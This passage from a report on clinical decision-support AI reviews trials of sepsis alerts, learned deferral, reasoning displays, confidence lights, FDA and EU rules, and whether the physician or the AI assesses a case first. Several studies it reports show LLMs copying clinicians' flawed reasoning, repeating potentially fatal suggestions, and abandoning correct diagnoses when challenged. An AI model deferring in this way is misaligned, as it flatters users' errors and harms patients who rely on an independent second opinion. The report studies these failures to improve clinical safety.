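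The researchers counted alerts in a way that favored the system. An alert for a patient with sepsis was correct if sepsis appeared anywhere in the top five conditions, but an alert for a patient without sepsis was false only if sepsis ranked first. If sepsis ranked third for a patient who didn't have it, the system could therefore issue an alert that the study didn't count as false. A simpler version, which estimated the likelihood of sepsis without ranking other conditions, reached 31.9%, which may be a safer guide to the gain. Two of the researchers also reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection. The system already requires a suspected infection before it issues an alert for a borderline score, so this finding is weaker support for the system than it seems.

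The LLM reads the notes of borderline patients but isn't used for the indeterminate cases. Notes might help there too, because they can mention a pregnancy or a transplant that doesn't show up in the numbers. But LLMs also make mistakes on unusual cases, and their stated confidence gives little warning of these mistakes.

*Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that clinicians answered "no infection suspected" to 18–22% of alerts once the LLM version was live, down from 25–30% with the original model. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 minutes to 112, but this difference could be due to chance.

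The lower dismissal rate is a good sign, but it shows only that clinicians agreed with the alerts more often. The abstract doesn't report how many alerts were right. Alerts also seem to have become more frequent. The abstract reports 2,539 over 20 months with the original model (about 127 a month) and 1,978 over eight months with the LLM (about 247 a month). If so, clinicians dismissed more alerts each month even though they dismissed a smaller share. One possible reason for the increase in alerts is that the LLM version considers patients with scores as low as 0.5, whereas the original threshold was 0.6.

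Few hospitals could build such a system themselves. The original model received more than $10 million in US government research funding over five years, according to its developers' blog post, *COMPOSER-LLM*.

### Learning when to hand over a case

COMPOSER doesn't compare its accuracy with a clinician's before abstaining. Learned deferral does this with a separate program, trained on past cases, that sends each new case to either the AI or the clinician, depending on which is likely to be more accurate.

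CoDoC, which Google published in 2023, is an early example. According to *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), it needs only a few hundred past cases, each with the AI's confidence score, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI was right in 99% of past cases with scores below 0.1 and clinicians in 97%, but that for scores between 0.4 and 0.6 the AI was right in 60% and clinicians in 80%. CoDoC would accept the AI's answer for a new patient with a score of 0.05 and send one with a score of 0.5 to a clinician. On past UK mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers.

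CoDoC doesn't receive the image, so if an unfamiliar patient gets a confident but wrong score, CoDoC accepts it. COMPOSER's check might have caught the case. The consequences are also greater with CoDoC, because no clinician looks at the cases it leaves to the AI.

Later work on mammograms gives the AI less freedom. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025) describes a study of more than 41,000 past examinations from the Dutch screening programme. The AI estimated the probability of cancer and its own uncertainty, and it decided alone only when the uncertainty was low. Two radiologists read the rest. According to Healthcare in Europe, this strategy would have found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000 examinations, similar to standard double reading. RSNA quotes one of the researchers as saying that sending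 women home without a radiologist's reading may be possible in the future but isn't yet.

These results, like CoDoC's, come from simulations that reuse readings radiologists made without the system. The simulations assume that a radiologist would read a mammogram the same way after learning that the AI was unsure about it, but the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gives reason to doubt this.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, made both with and without AI. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI 92.3%. A system that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist for each case was also right 92.0% of the time. Adding a third option, a radiologist with the AI's advice, raised accuracy to 97.5%, and the system in effect learned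 when to show that advice. It sent 38% of cases to a radiologist.

That result is promising for calibrated reliance because the system could keep bad advice away from clinicians without requiring them to recognize it. But the researchers had to merge the radiologists' readings into those of a single imaginary expert, and on two larger datasets they simulated the AI-assisted readings. The best version also reached 97.5% without using the images, relying only on the name of the condition, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. It had learned which reader was better at which condition, so it could not detect that a particular patient was unusual.

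A program can also wait for more information before deciding. *DoC* (2026) describes a model that follows the conversation at an emergency and, at each point, either gives a diagnosis or waits for more information. One clinician with emergency medical training did the same task on 60 simulated cases. After 30% of the conversation, the model was right in 70% of cases and the clinician in 62%. By the end, the model was right in 80% and the clinician in 90%. COMPOSER also allows for waiting. It tries again every hour, so a patient whose record was too sparse at noon may have enough results for a score by one o'clock. However, more data of the same kind won't help a patient whose condition was absent from the training data.

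## Showing physicians the AI's reasoning or a confidence rating

Learned deferral protects clinicians from some bad advice by deciding who handles each case, but most co-pilots leave clinicians to judge the advice themselves. Developers can try to make that easier by showing the reasoning behind the advice, a list of alternatives or a rating of how likely the advice is to be right. Two randomized trials from 2026 tested such displays, and in each trial one display raised physicians' scores. It is less clear whether either display helped physicians tell wrong advice from right.

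### Four groups of radiologists, three displays

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a series of diagnostic puzzles. Each case had a few lines about the patient and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

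A control group of 24 worked without AI. The other three groups saw advice from a 2024 version of GPT-4, which the researchers had prompted differently for each group. One group got a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another got five possible diagnoses, most likely first, each with a short justification. The third got one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left the model's mistakes in the advice.

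| Display | Radiologists | AI's answer right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five | 30 | 65% (first on the list), 80% (anywhere on it) | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Reasoning | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning also scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw only its diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list. The radiologists found the three displays about equally helpful, so a hospital that chose a display by asking its doctors would have missed the difference. Even the radiologists who saw the reasoning did worse than the AI alone.

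The next table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the AI's, or the first one on the list. Where two figures appear, the first is for advice with a correct explanation and the second is for advice with a flawed one.

| Display | Followed when the AI was right | Followed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 90.1%, 81.2% | 25.0%, 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7%, 75.0% | 63.3%, 80.0% |
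| Reasoning | 90.8%, 94.0% | 30.4% (all flawed) |

The first diagnosis on the AI's list of five was wrong in seven cases. In three of those, the correct diagnosis was second, yet the radiologists mostly gave the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop searching for other diagnoses. That could explain why the radiologists missed diagnoses that weren't on the list, but not why they passed over the correct one when it was second.

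Differences between the cases may explain part of the contrast. The bare diagnosis was wrong in five cases and the reasoned one in four, so the list was wrong in at least two cases where the bare diagnosis was right, and its wrong answers in those cases may have been unusually convincing. The researchers also marked incomplete answers as wrong, such as a radiologist's answer of "metabolic toxicity" for a patient with manganese poisoning, so some of the advice counted as wrong may have been partly right.

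### Where the extra accuracy came from

In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often whether the AI gave its reasoning or only a diagnosis. This result doesn't support their conclusion that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors, although reasoning may help compared with the list.

The underlying counts can be calculated from the published percentages and group sizes. When the AI gave only a diagnosis, it was right and the radiologist agreed in 320 of 480 judgements (66.7%). When it also gave its reasoning, this happened in 340 of 460 (73.9%). That 7.2-point difference accounts for the entire gap in accuracy between the two groups, so the share of judgements in which the radiologist was right and the AI was wrong must have been about the same in both. Catching more of the AI's errors therefore can't explain the gap.

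Two things can explain reasoning's 7.2-point advantage over the bare diagnosis. First, GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when it gave its reasoning. Radiologists followed 88.9% of right advice when they saw a bare diagnosis, so the extra right answer accounted for at most 4.4 points (0.05 × 0.889 ≈ 0.044), and for less if some radiologists would have solved that case anyway. Second, radiologists followed right advice more often when they saw the reasoning, 92.4% of the time, which added the other 2.8 points (0.80 × 0.035 = 0.028). So as much as three-fifths of the advantage may have come from a better prompt, which a developer could use without displaying the reasoning.

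Spitzer and colleagues ran their own check using only the cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Judging from the percentages, there were eight. Accuracy on these was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, 94.0% with reasoning and 95.8% with the list. Reasoning had no significant advantage, and the list did slightly better. With scores this high, the AI must have been right in nearly all eight cases, so the check provides little evidence about wrong advice.

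In another of their analyses, which covers all the cases and adjusts for whether the AI was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with a diagnosis alone. Showing the reasoning therefore probably helps, most likely by making right answers more convincing. That is useful, given how much sound advice the clinicians in Kenya neglected. But it differs from the benefit the researchers describe, and it would help little with a patient for whom the AI is usually wrong.

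### A traffic light beside each recommendation

A rating addresses reliability more directly than an explanation does. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, faulty advice lowered trained physicians' scores by about 14 points. They then tested a rating in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training judged six vignettes and could consult recommendations from GPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a coloured light. The second group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

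According to the trial's registration, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each give the recommendation a confidence score, and the software averages the three scores. GPT-5.1 also generates the recommendation, so one of the scores is for its own output. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

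Here is how the light would treat three recommendations, with invented ratings and a test accuracy of 90%.

| Recommendation | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.1 | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and cites a test that nobody did | 30% | 45% | 60% | 45% | Red |
| Right | 95% | 92% | 98% | 95% | Orange |
| Wrong, because of a danger that all three models overlook | 96% | 94% | 98% | 96% | Orange |

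A case in Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, gives a possible example of the third row. A 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma has a racing heart. One AI recommended adenosine, the standard drug for her heart rhythm, but adenosine can dangerously narrow the airways of someone with asthma. The correct answer was verapamil. If all three judges know the standard treatment but overlook the asthma, their agreement gives no further reason to trust the recommendation, and the physician sees the same orange light as for sound advice.

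Averaging helps only when the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each model approves 20% of wrong recommendations. If their errors are independent, all three approve a wrong recommendation only 0.8% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). But if half of each model's mistaken approvals come from a blind spot that all three share, they all approve at least 10% of wrong recommendations, more than 12 times as many. Adding more models with the same blind spot would not bring the figure below 10%.

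LLMs from different companies are trained on overlapping text, so they probably share some blind spots. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* reports that a misleading appeal to authority cut the models' average accuracy on text questions from 84.8% to 63.7%, but the average doesn't show whether they chose the same wrong answers. Mercor (2026), a company that sells training data to AI developers, gives a more direct example, though only one. Given the same heart tracing, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models all reported the same non-existent sign of a heart attack in every run and recommended emergency treatment. If three models like these had judged that diagnosis, they would have rated it highly.

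### What the 7.6 points can and can't show

The trial was an easier test of the rating than ordinary use would be, because the researchers had planted the errors. No model had arrived at them by its own reasoning, and even GPT-5.1 could probably detect that the altered text didn't fit the vignette. In practice, the errors would be GPT-5.1's own, which it is much more likely to approve. The hardest to catch would concern patients unlike any in the training data, where the other two models may well fail too.

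The published result also combines sound and faulty advice in one score. If all of the gain came from the three faulty recommendations, it was about 15 points on each. But the light may have made physicians warier of all the advice, raising their scores by more than that on the faulty advice and lowering them on the sound advice. Only separate scores could show whether the light widened the gap between *c* and *w*, the shares of right and wrong advice that clinicians follow.

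The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the test accuracy figure, because everyone in that group saw both. The researchers meant the figure to remind physicians that ChatGPT is fallible, but current models score so high on medical exams that it could easily have the opposite effect. In this trial it would have been badly misleading, since the researchers had made half of the advice wrong. If the display worked, it was probably because of the light.

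In a clinic, red lights would be less dependable than in the trial. Suppose the light turns red for 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. When half of the recommendations are wrong, 90% of red lights are justified. When 5% are wrong, the formula for positive predictive value gives

(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32.

Two red lights in three would then be false alarms, and physicians might learn to disregard them, as nurses do with sepsis alerts.

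### When explanations make wrong answers convincing

Reading an explanation takes effort, and doctors may trust an answer more because it comes with one. This may be why misleading explanations lowered medical students' accuracy, and why physicians resisted far fewer of an LLM's wrong answers when a citation seemed to support them.

Agentic AI systems use tools while they reason, for instance to search guidelines, run a clinical calculator or enlarge part of an image, and may show each step, which gives physicians more to examine. Yan and colleagues gave 315 cases with images to OpenAI's o3 with tools, o3 without tools and the older GPT-4o. Three physicians, who didn't know which system had produced which answer, ranked the answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. The physicians also judged the reasoning of the two versions of o3. Yan and colleagues defined over-reliance as ranking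 a wrong answer first, and aversion as ranking a right answer second or third.

| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 35% | 22% |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong answers ranked first) | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| Aversion (share of right answers not ranked first) | 4.6% | 52.9% |

Much of the fall in aversion from 52.9% to 4.6% may come from the ranking. Only one answer could be first, so when both versions of o3 were right, at least one of them had to count as a case of aversion. The same rule distorts over-reliance, because some answer had to come first even when all three were wrong. A physician ranking at random would put a third of wrong answers first, so both over-reliance rates are better than chance. The physicians never had to treat a patient or change a decision of their own, which makes these rates hard to compare with *w* in other studies.

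The physicians' judgements of the reasoning are more worrying. They preferred the agentic reasoning in 265 of the 315 cases, although it led to the right answer in only 110. This means they preferred reasoning that ended in a wrong answer in at least 155 cases. The alternative may have been worse, but the most common reason for the preference, in 119 cases, was that the AI had cited literature or guidelines. A real guideline can still support a wrong decision about a particular patient. The physicians most often rejected the agentic reasoning because it went in circles.

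They judged the final answers better than this suggests, ranking o3 with tools first in about 95% of the cases where it was right and 24% of those where it was wrong. So a persuasive explanation didn't simply carry them along. (An LLM decided which answers were right, and there were only three physicians.)

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between how doctors felt and how they performed. It studied AICare, a tool in daily use in two specialties that plots a patient's risk over time and lets the doctor open the data behind each risk factor. Sixteen kidney specialists and obstetricians assessed patients with and without the tool. They were more confident with it and found the work less taxing, but they were about as accurate as without it. With so few participants, the study could have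 missed a modest improvement in accuracy. If accuracy did not improve, the added confidence would worsen calibration in doctors who were already overconfident.

In that study, the senior doctors used the display to open more of the data and look for reasons to disagree, while the juniors used it to organize their own analysis. An explanation that can be checked is therefore most useful to people who already know what to look for.

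Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, arguing that trying to explain opaque models to their users is misconceived. They say the explanations often don't describe what the model actually computed, and that developers would do better to verify that its outputs are right. They are probably correct that an explanation is poor evidence of how a model works, since an LLM can write a plausible rationale for an answer it reached in some other way.

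The rationale can still be useful to a doctor. If the AI had answered only "ALS" in the myasthenia case from Lahore, the doctor would not have seen its reference to a test that nobody had done. Statements about the patient are the most useful part of an explanation, because a doctor can check them against the chart in seconds, whether or not they reflect the model's computation. General medical statements are harder to check, and doctors need the most help with them in cases outside their specialty.

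### Making physicians stop and think

Showing the AI's reasoning or a confidence rating doesn't help physicians who don't look at it, so some designers propose cognitive forcing, in which the software makes the user pause or answer a question before accepting the advice. The evidence from clinicians is mostly indirect, but it suggests that requiring a click isn't enough. Penda's clinicians had to acknowledge every red alert before continuing, but they still ignored nearly a quarter of them in the randomized trial. Ticking a box also didn't seem to stop some clinicians from taking an AI's abstention as a "no".

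Physicians are more likely to catch faulty advice if the software asks a question that makes them recheck the record, such as which finding counts most against the suggested diagnosis. But the Lahore trials already had physicians do something similar, writing down findings for and against each diagnosis they listed, and faulty advice in the first trial still lowered their scores. Their scores might have been even lower without this requirement, but every group had to follow it, so the trials can't show whether it helped. A physician can also write down the findings against a diagnosis after making up her mind, or copy them from the AI.

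Questions also take time, so combining them with a rating is attractive. If the invented light described above rated 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, asking a 30-second question about each would take more than eight hours. Asking about only the 140 red ones would take 70 minutes and cover 45 of the 50 errors. The other five errors are orange recommendations that the judges approved by mistake. If there were a shared blind spot, these would include recommendations for the most unusual patients. Asking about a few randomly chosen orange recommendations would give a hospital some idea of how often the judges approve wrong ones.

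Forced pauses may also push physicians towards under-reliance. If questions appear only when the software is doubtful, physicians can finish faster by rejecting the advice, and some of the advice they reject will be right. A trial would have to count both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected advice, and it would have to run for months because people get used to answering the same question.

### What US guidance asks of a display

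In the United States, the legal definition of a medical device excludes some decision-support software, which can then reach clinicians without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. The FDA published the current version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January (Faruq and Deoras, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). It replaced a 2022 version.

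Software must meet four criteria to avoid regulation as a device. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from ordinary medical information, and it must offer recommendations without directing the clinician's judgement. It must also show the basis of each recommendation, so that the clinician can review it independently and doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state which patients the software is for and what data it needs. It should also describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm, in enough detail for a clinician to judge whether the data represent her own patients, and identify groups for whom performance is untested or highly variable. With each recommendation, the software should show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. The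 most important information should come first, to avoid overload.

The guidance doesn't call for a confidence rating, but several of these items help with unfamiliar patients more directly than step-by-step reasoning or a traffic light does. A note that the developers never tested the model on pregnant women would alert a doctor to a problem that three confident LLMs might miss. Such a note would be much harder to write for an LLM adviser than for a sepsis model.

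The FDA also discusses automation bias, including errors of both commission and omission, and reasons that the bias grows when time is short. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion, however good its explanations, so a sepsis alarm remains a regulated device. Software that reads scans also remains a regulated device.

The radiology trial raises doubts about how the guidance treats lists. A ranked list of options meets the third criterion, whereas a single specific diagnosis normally fails it, although the FDA says that it won't enforce the requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate. In the trial, radiologists who saw five options followed wrong advice more than twice as often as those who saw one, even though it is reasonable to expect several options to leave more room for judgement. This is one trial with an old model, and its software would have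 counted as a device anyway because it analysed images. Still, the result suggests that developers should test a list before assuming that it protects judgement. The guidance says only that developers may need to do such usability testing in some cases.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

Unlike the US criteria, which describe unregulated software, the European rule applies to regulated software. Article 14 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including through suitable interface tools. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it performs unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

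The article doesn't specify how to comply, so a developer could try written reasoning, a rating, a warning or training for users. Awareness is the weakest of its requirements, since the physicians in Lahore followed faulty advice despite their training. The requirement that users be able to notice unexpected performance is stronger, and a display that shows the same orange light for sound advice and for a shared blind spot would do little to meet it.

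None of this binds makers of medical devices yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026 that amended the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Medical devices belong to the second group, and Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that lawmakers kept them within the high-risk rules.

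That could still change. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate European Commission proposal of 16 December 2025 that would move medical devices to another part of the Act's annex. Most of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, do not apply directly to products listed there, so any duty to design displays for human oversight would have to come from medical device law instead.

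## Whether the physician or the AI should assess the case first

Developers can have a co-pilot give its advice before the physician has formed an opinion, after she has written one down, or continuously while she talks to the patient. Timing matters because of anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first answer one sees or thinks of.

A disappointing result with GPT-4 prompted a randomized trial of whether the physician or the AI should assess the case first. In late 2023, Goh and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. All could use their normal reference sources, and half also had GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of two points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92% with a prompt that the researchers had refined. Poor prompting, anchoring on first impressions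 and dismissing correct suggestions might explain why physicians didn't benefit, but Sánchez points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

The 92% is the share of points earned, not the share of diagnoses that were correct. Of the 19 points for each vignette, 15 were for listing three plausible diagnoses with findings for and against each. The final diagnosis and the next steps were worth two points each. This scoring may have exaggerated the model's lead, because an LLM can write out a thorough list of findings in seconds, while the physicians were working against the clock.

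### Two orders of work

A year later, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same vignettes and scoring to test a version of GPT-4 instructed to work alongside a clinician. The trial randomly assigned 27 clinicians to get the AI's opinion before assessing the case themselves and 43 to get it afterward.

| Step | AI first | AI second |
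|---|---|---|
| 1 | The clinician pastes the vignette into the AI | The clinician writes her answers, using ordinary references |
| 2 | The AI gives five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps | She pastes the vignette and her answers into the AI |
| 3 | She can question the AI and ask it to compare their views | The AI gives its own diagnoses and next steps, then compares them with hers |
| 4 | She writes her answers | She can question the AI, then keeps or revises her answers |

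The comparison is a table with a row for each diagnosis, showing whether the clinician, the AI or both proposed it, with comments on the evidence for and against it. Suppose a clinician thinks a breathless patient has pneumonia, and the AI lists both pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung. The table would show that both proposed pneumonia and only the AI proposed a clot. It might list a swollen calf as evidence for a clot and a high fever as evidence against it. The clinician can then concentrate on the disagreement instead of reading two full analyses. In practice, the AI left out the comparison in 10% of the cases where it gave the second opinion.

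### Scores for each order

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians with AI second | 82% |
| Clinicians with AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The trial's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median.)

Clinicians who saw the AI first scored an estimated 3.0 points higher than those who assessed the case first (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). That calculation treated every case as independent, although each clinician contributed about four, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The trial therefore doesn't settle which order gives better answers.

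The 75% comes from the answers that the AI-second group wrote before consulting the AI, so the rise from 75% to 82% includes any gain from simply looking at the case again. No group took a second look without AI for comparison. Still, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

Everett and colleagues credit their system's design for producing a larger gain than the 2024 trial found, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both. Those scores are good evidence that a better model doesn't explain the difference, but other things had changed. In the newer trial, a facilitator showed the clinicians how to paste the whole case into the AI, and only about 9% had never used generative AI, while 16% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used an LLM. Neither group in the newer trial had ordinary GPT-4 without the special instructions.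 The two trials' confidence intervals also overlap, so the true benefits may differ less than the headline figures do.

### Whether clinicians anchor on the AI

Everett and colleagues suspected that clinicians who saw the AI's answers first would anchor on them, but they didn't measure this, and the scores don't show whether it happened. A clinician who copied everything from the AI would have scored about 87%, so clinicians could have averaged 85% with or without much careful judgement. To test for anchoring, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the AI is wrong.

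*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI gave its confidence in each finding and added a red triangle if the confidence was at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording provisional answers, which they could then revise.

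| | AI visible from the start | AI shown after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Reported a finding when AI confidence was 55–59% (no triangle) | 20% | 25% |
| Reported a finding when AI confidence was 60–65% (triangle) | 48% | 40% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

(The last two rows cover only the findings on which radiologists usually agree.)

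The second and third rows are the best evidence of anchoring. The AI was almost equally confident about findings just above and just below the 60% line, but radiologists who saw its output from the start were 28 percentage points more likely to report those just above it. The other group was 15 points more likely to do so, although they made nearly all their judgements before seeing any triangles. Those 15 points must therefore come mostly from differences between the images, and the remaining 13 or so are the effect of the triangle.

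Recording an answer first made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI, both when it was wrong and when it was right. In the formula for team accuracy, *w* fell from 38% to 34% and *c* from 96% to 94%. These differences are small and uncertain. Because the AI was right on 94% of all findings, a small loss on its right answers can cancel a larger gain on its wrong ones. After seeing the AI's answers, the radiologists who had answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements. That was about 5% of the judgements on which they and the AI disagreed, although the AI was more accurate than they were.

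Doctors in another study showed the opposite pattern. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), physicians diagnosed 82 difficult hormone disorders. Five junior specialists made their own diagnoses before reviewing an AI's, while three other junior specialists and three residents had the AI from the start. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but the final answers of the doctors who diagnosed first were closer to the AI's. Each doctor's correlation with the AI ranged from 0.72 to 0.88 in that group and from 0.29 to 0.75 in the other.

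With so few doctors, individual habits could explain much of this. The specialists may also have had better reason to defer. Their AI was right in 57% of cases and junior specialists without AI in only 35%, whereas the radiologists were nearly as accurate as their AI. A doctor who has to write down an answer first can still replace it with the AI's, but the record lets a hospital see which answers she changed and whether she was right to change them.

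### When the AI anchors on the clinician

When the AI gave the second opinion in Everett and colleagues' trial, it was instructed to analyse the case before considering the clinician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it wasn't doing so. The researchers therefore compared 29 cases from each group, matched by vignette. The AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received those diagnoses, and in 3% when it hadn't. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

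The researchers added this small check after the trial, but the difference is large. It is also easy to explain, because an LLM generates each word from everything in the conversation, including the clinician's answers it was told to ignore.

Some of the same researchers measured the consequences in a follow-up, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026). They gave 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to eight models in 21 settings. Each model analysed each case without a clinician's reasoning, with an expert's reasoning, and with flawed reasoning. To make the flawed version, they removed the correct diagnosis from the expert's list and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. They also told the models not to mimic the clinician.

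With the flawed reasoning, the models listed the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Of those that physicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

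The expert's reasoning had a larger effect in the other direction, raising the share of lists with the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points. This gain is a weak reason to show the AI what the clinician thinks, because the expert's list already contained the correct diagnosis. An AI that copies that list tells the clinician nothing new, though it may help her rank her options. A second opinion is most valuable when the clinician has missed the diagnosis, and in those cases her reasoning made most of the models perform worse.

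### Why agreement has to be independent

Agreement from a second doctor is reassuring because she could have disagreed. Agreement from an AI that copies the first opinion is much less reassuring. In an invented example, a physician is right in 700 of 1,000 cases, and an AI working independently is right in 90% of cases, whether or not the physician is right. When both are wrong, they choose the same wrong diagnosis a fifth of the time. The second column shows the results if the same AI copies the physician's diagnosis in half of all cases.

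| | Independent AI | AI that copies half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the physician is right | 630 of 700 | 665 of 700 |
| Agrees when the physician is wrong | 6 of 300 | 153 of 300 |
| Chance that a diagnosis they agree on is right | 99% | 81% |
| Offers the right diagnosis when the physician is wrong | 270 of 300 | 135 of 300 |

The copying AI agrees with the physician more often and catches half as many of her mistakes. She would probably find it more pleasant to work with, and she cannot tell from a single case whether it reached her diagnosis independently. In Everett and colleagues' trial, about 97% of clinicians said the AI's recommendations increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses.

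Arguing with the AI doesn't necessarily help. Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician challenge each model's chosen diagnosis. When GPT-4o was wrong and the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, it switched every time. When it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, it switched 97% of the time. Suppose a physician thinks that she is 70% likely to be right in a disagreement with GPT-4o. If it then gives way, her estimate should rise only to

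(0.70 × 1.00) / (0.70 × 1.00 + 0.30 × 0.97) ≈ 0.71.

GPT-5 with reasoning switched to the clinician's answer in about 27% of cases where the clinician was right and 6% where the clinician was wrong. If it switches, the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.91 that the clinician is right, so its agreement is useful evidence. But it also rejected nearly three-quarters of valid corrections, which makes it poorly suited to talking a case through.

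### Keeping the two opinions apart

Software can prevent the AI from drifting towards the clinician's diagnosis by withholding that diagnosis until the AI has assessed the case. The clinician first records her opinion in the program. The AI then analyses the case using only the history, examination and test results. Afterwards, the program sends both opinions to the AI for comparison and keeps the AI's original list of diagnoses on screen in case the comparison understates a disagreement.

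When the clinician sees the AI's opinion and when the AI sees the clinician's are separate choices, so a developer can have each assess the case before seeing the other's opinion. Everett and colleagues' trial didn't test this arrangement. Clinicians who got the AI's opinion first could anchor on it, and those who got it second gave the AI their own views beforehand. A few clinicians in the AI-second group may have kept both opinions independent by accident when they broke the instructions and pasted in only the vignette.

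Patients may also prefer physicians to assess the case first. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about hypothetical consultations were averse to diagnostic AI, except when the physician saw its output only after making her own assessment.

Hiding the clinician's view from the AI is harder with real records than with vignettes. A referral letter may include "suspected appendicitis", and an order for a particular scan can reveal the same suspicion. A background checker like the one in Kenya has to see the diagnosis to check it. In such cases, changing the prompt can help. GPT-5 without extended reasoning lost 10.4 points when Lopez and colleagues gave it the flawed reasoning, but the loss disappeared when the same text began with a statement that the clinician wasn't confident in it. The models still benefited from good reasoning,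 but the statement didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions, so it is a weaker safeguard than withholding the clinician's opinion.

### Advice throughout the consultation

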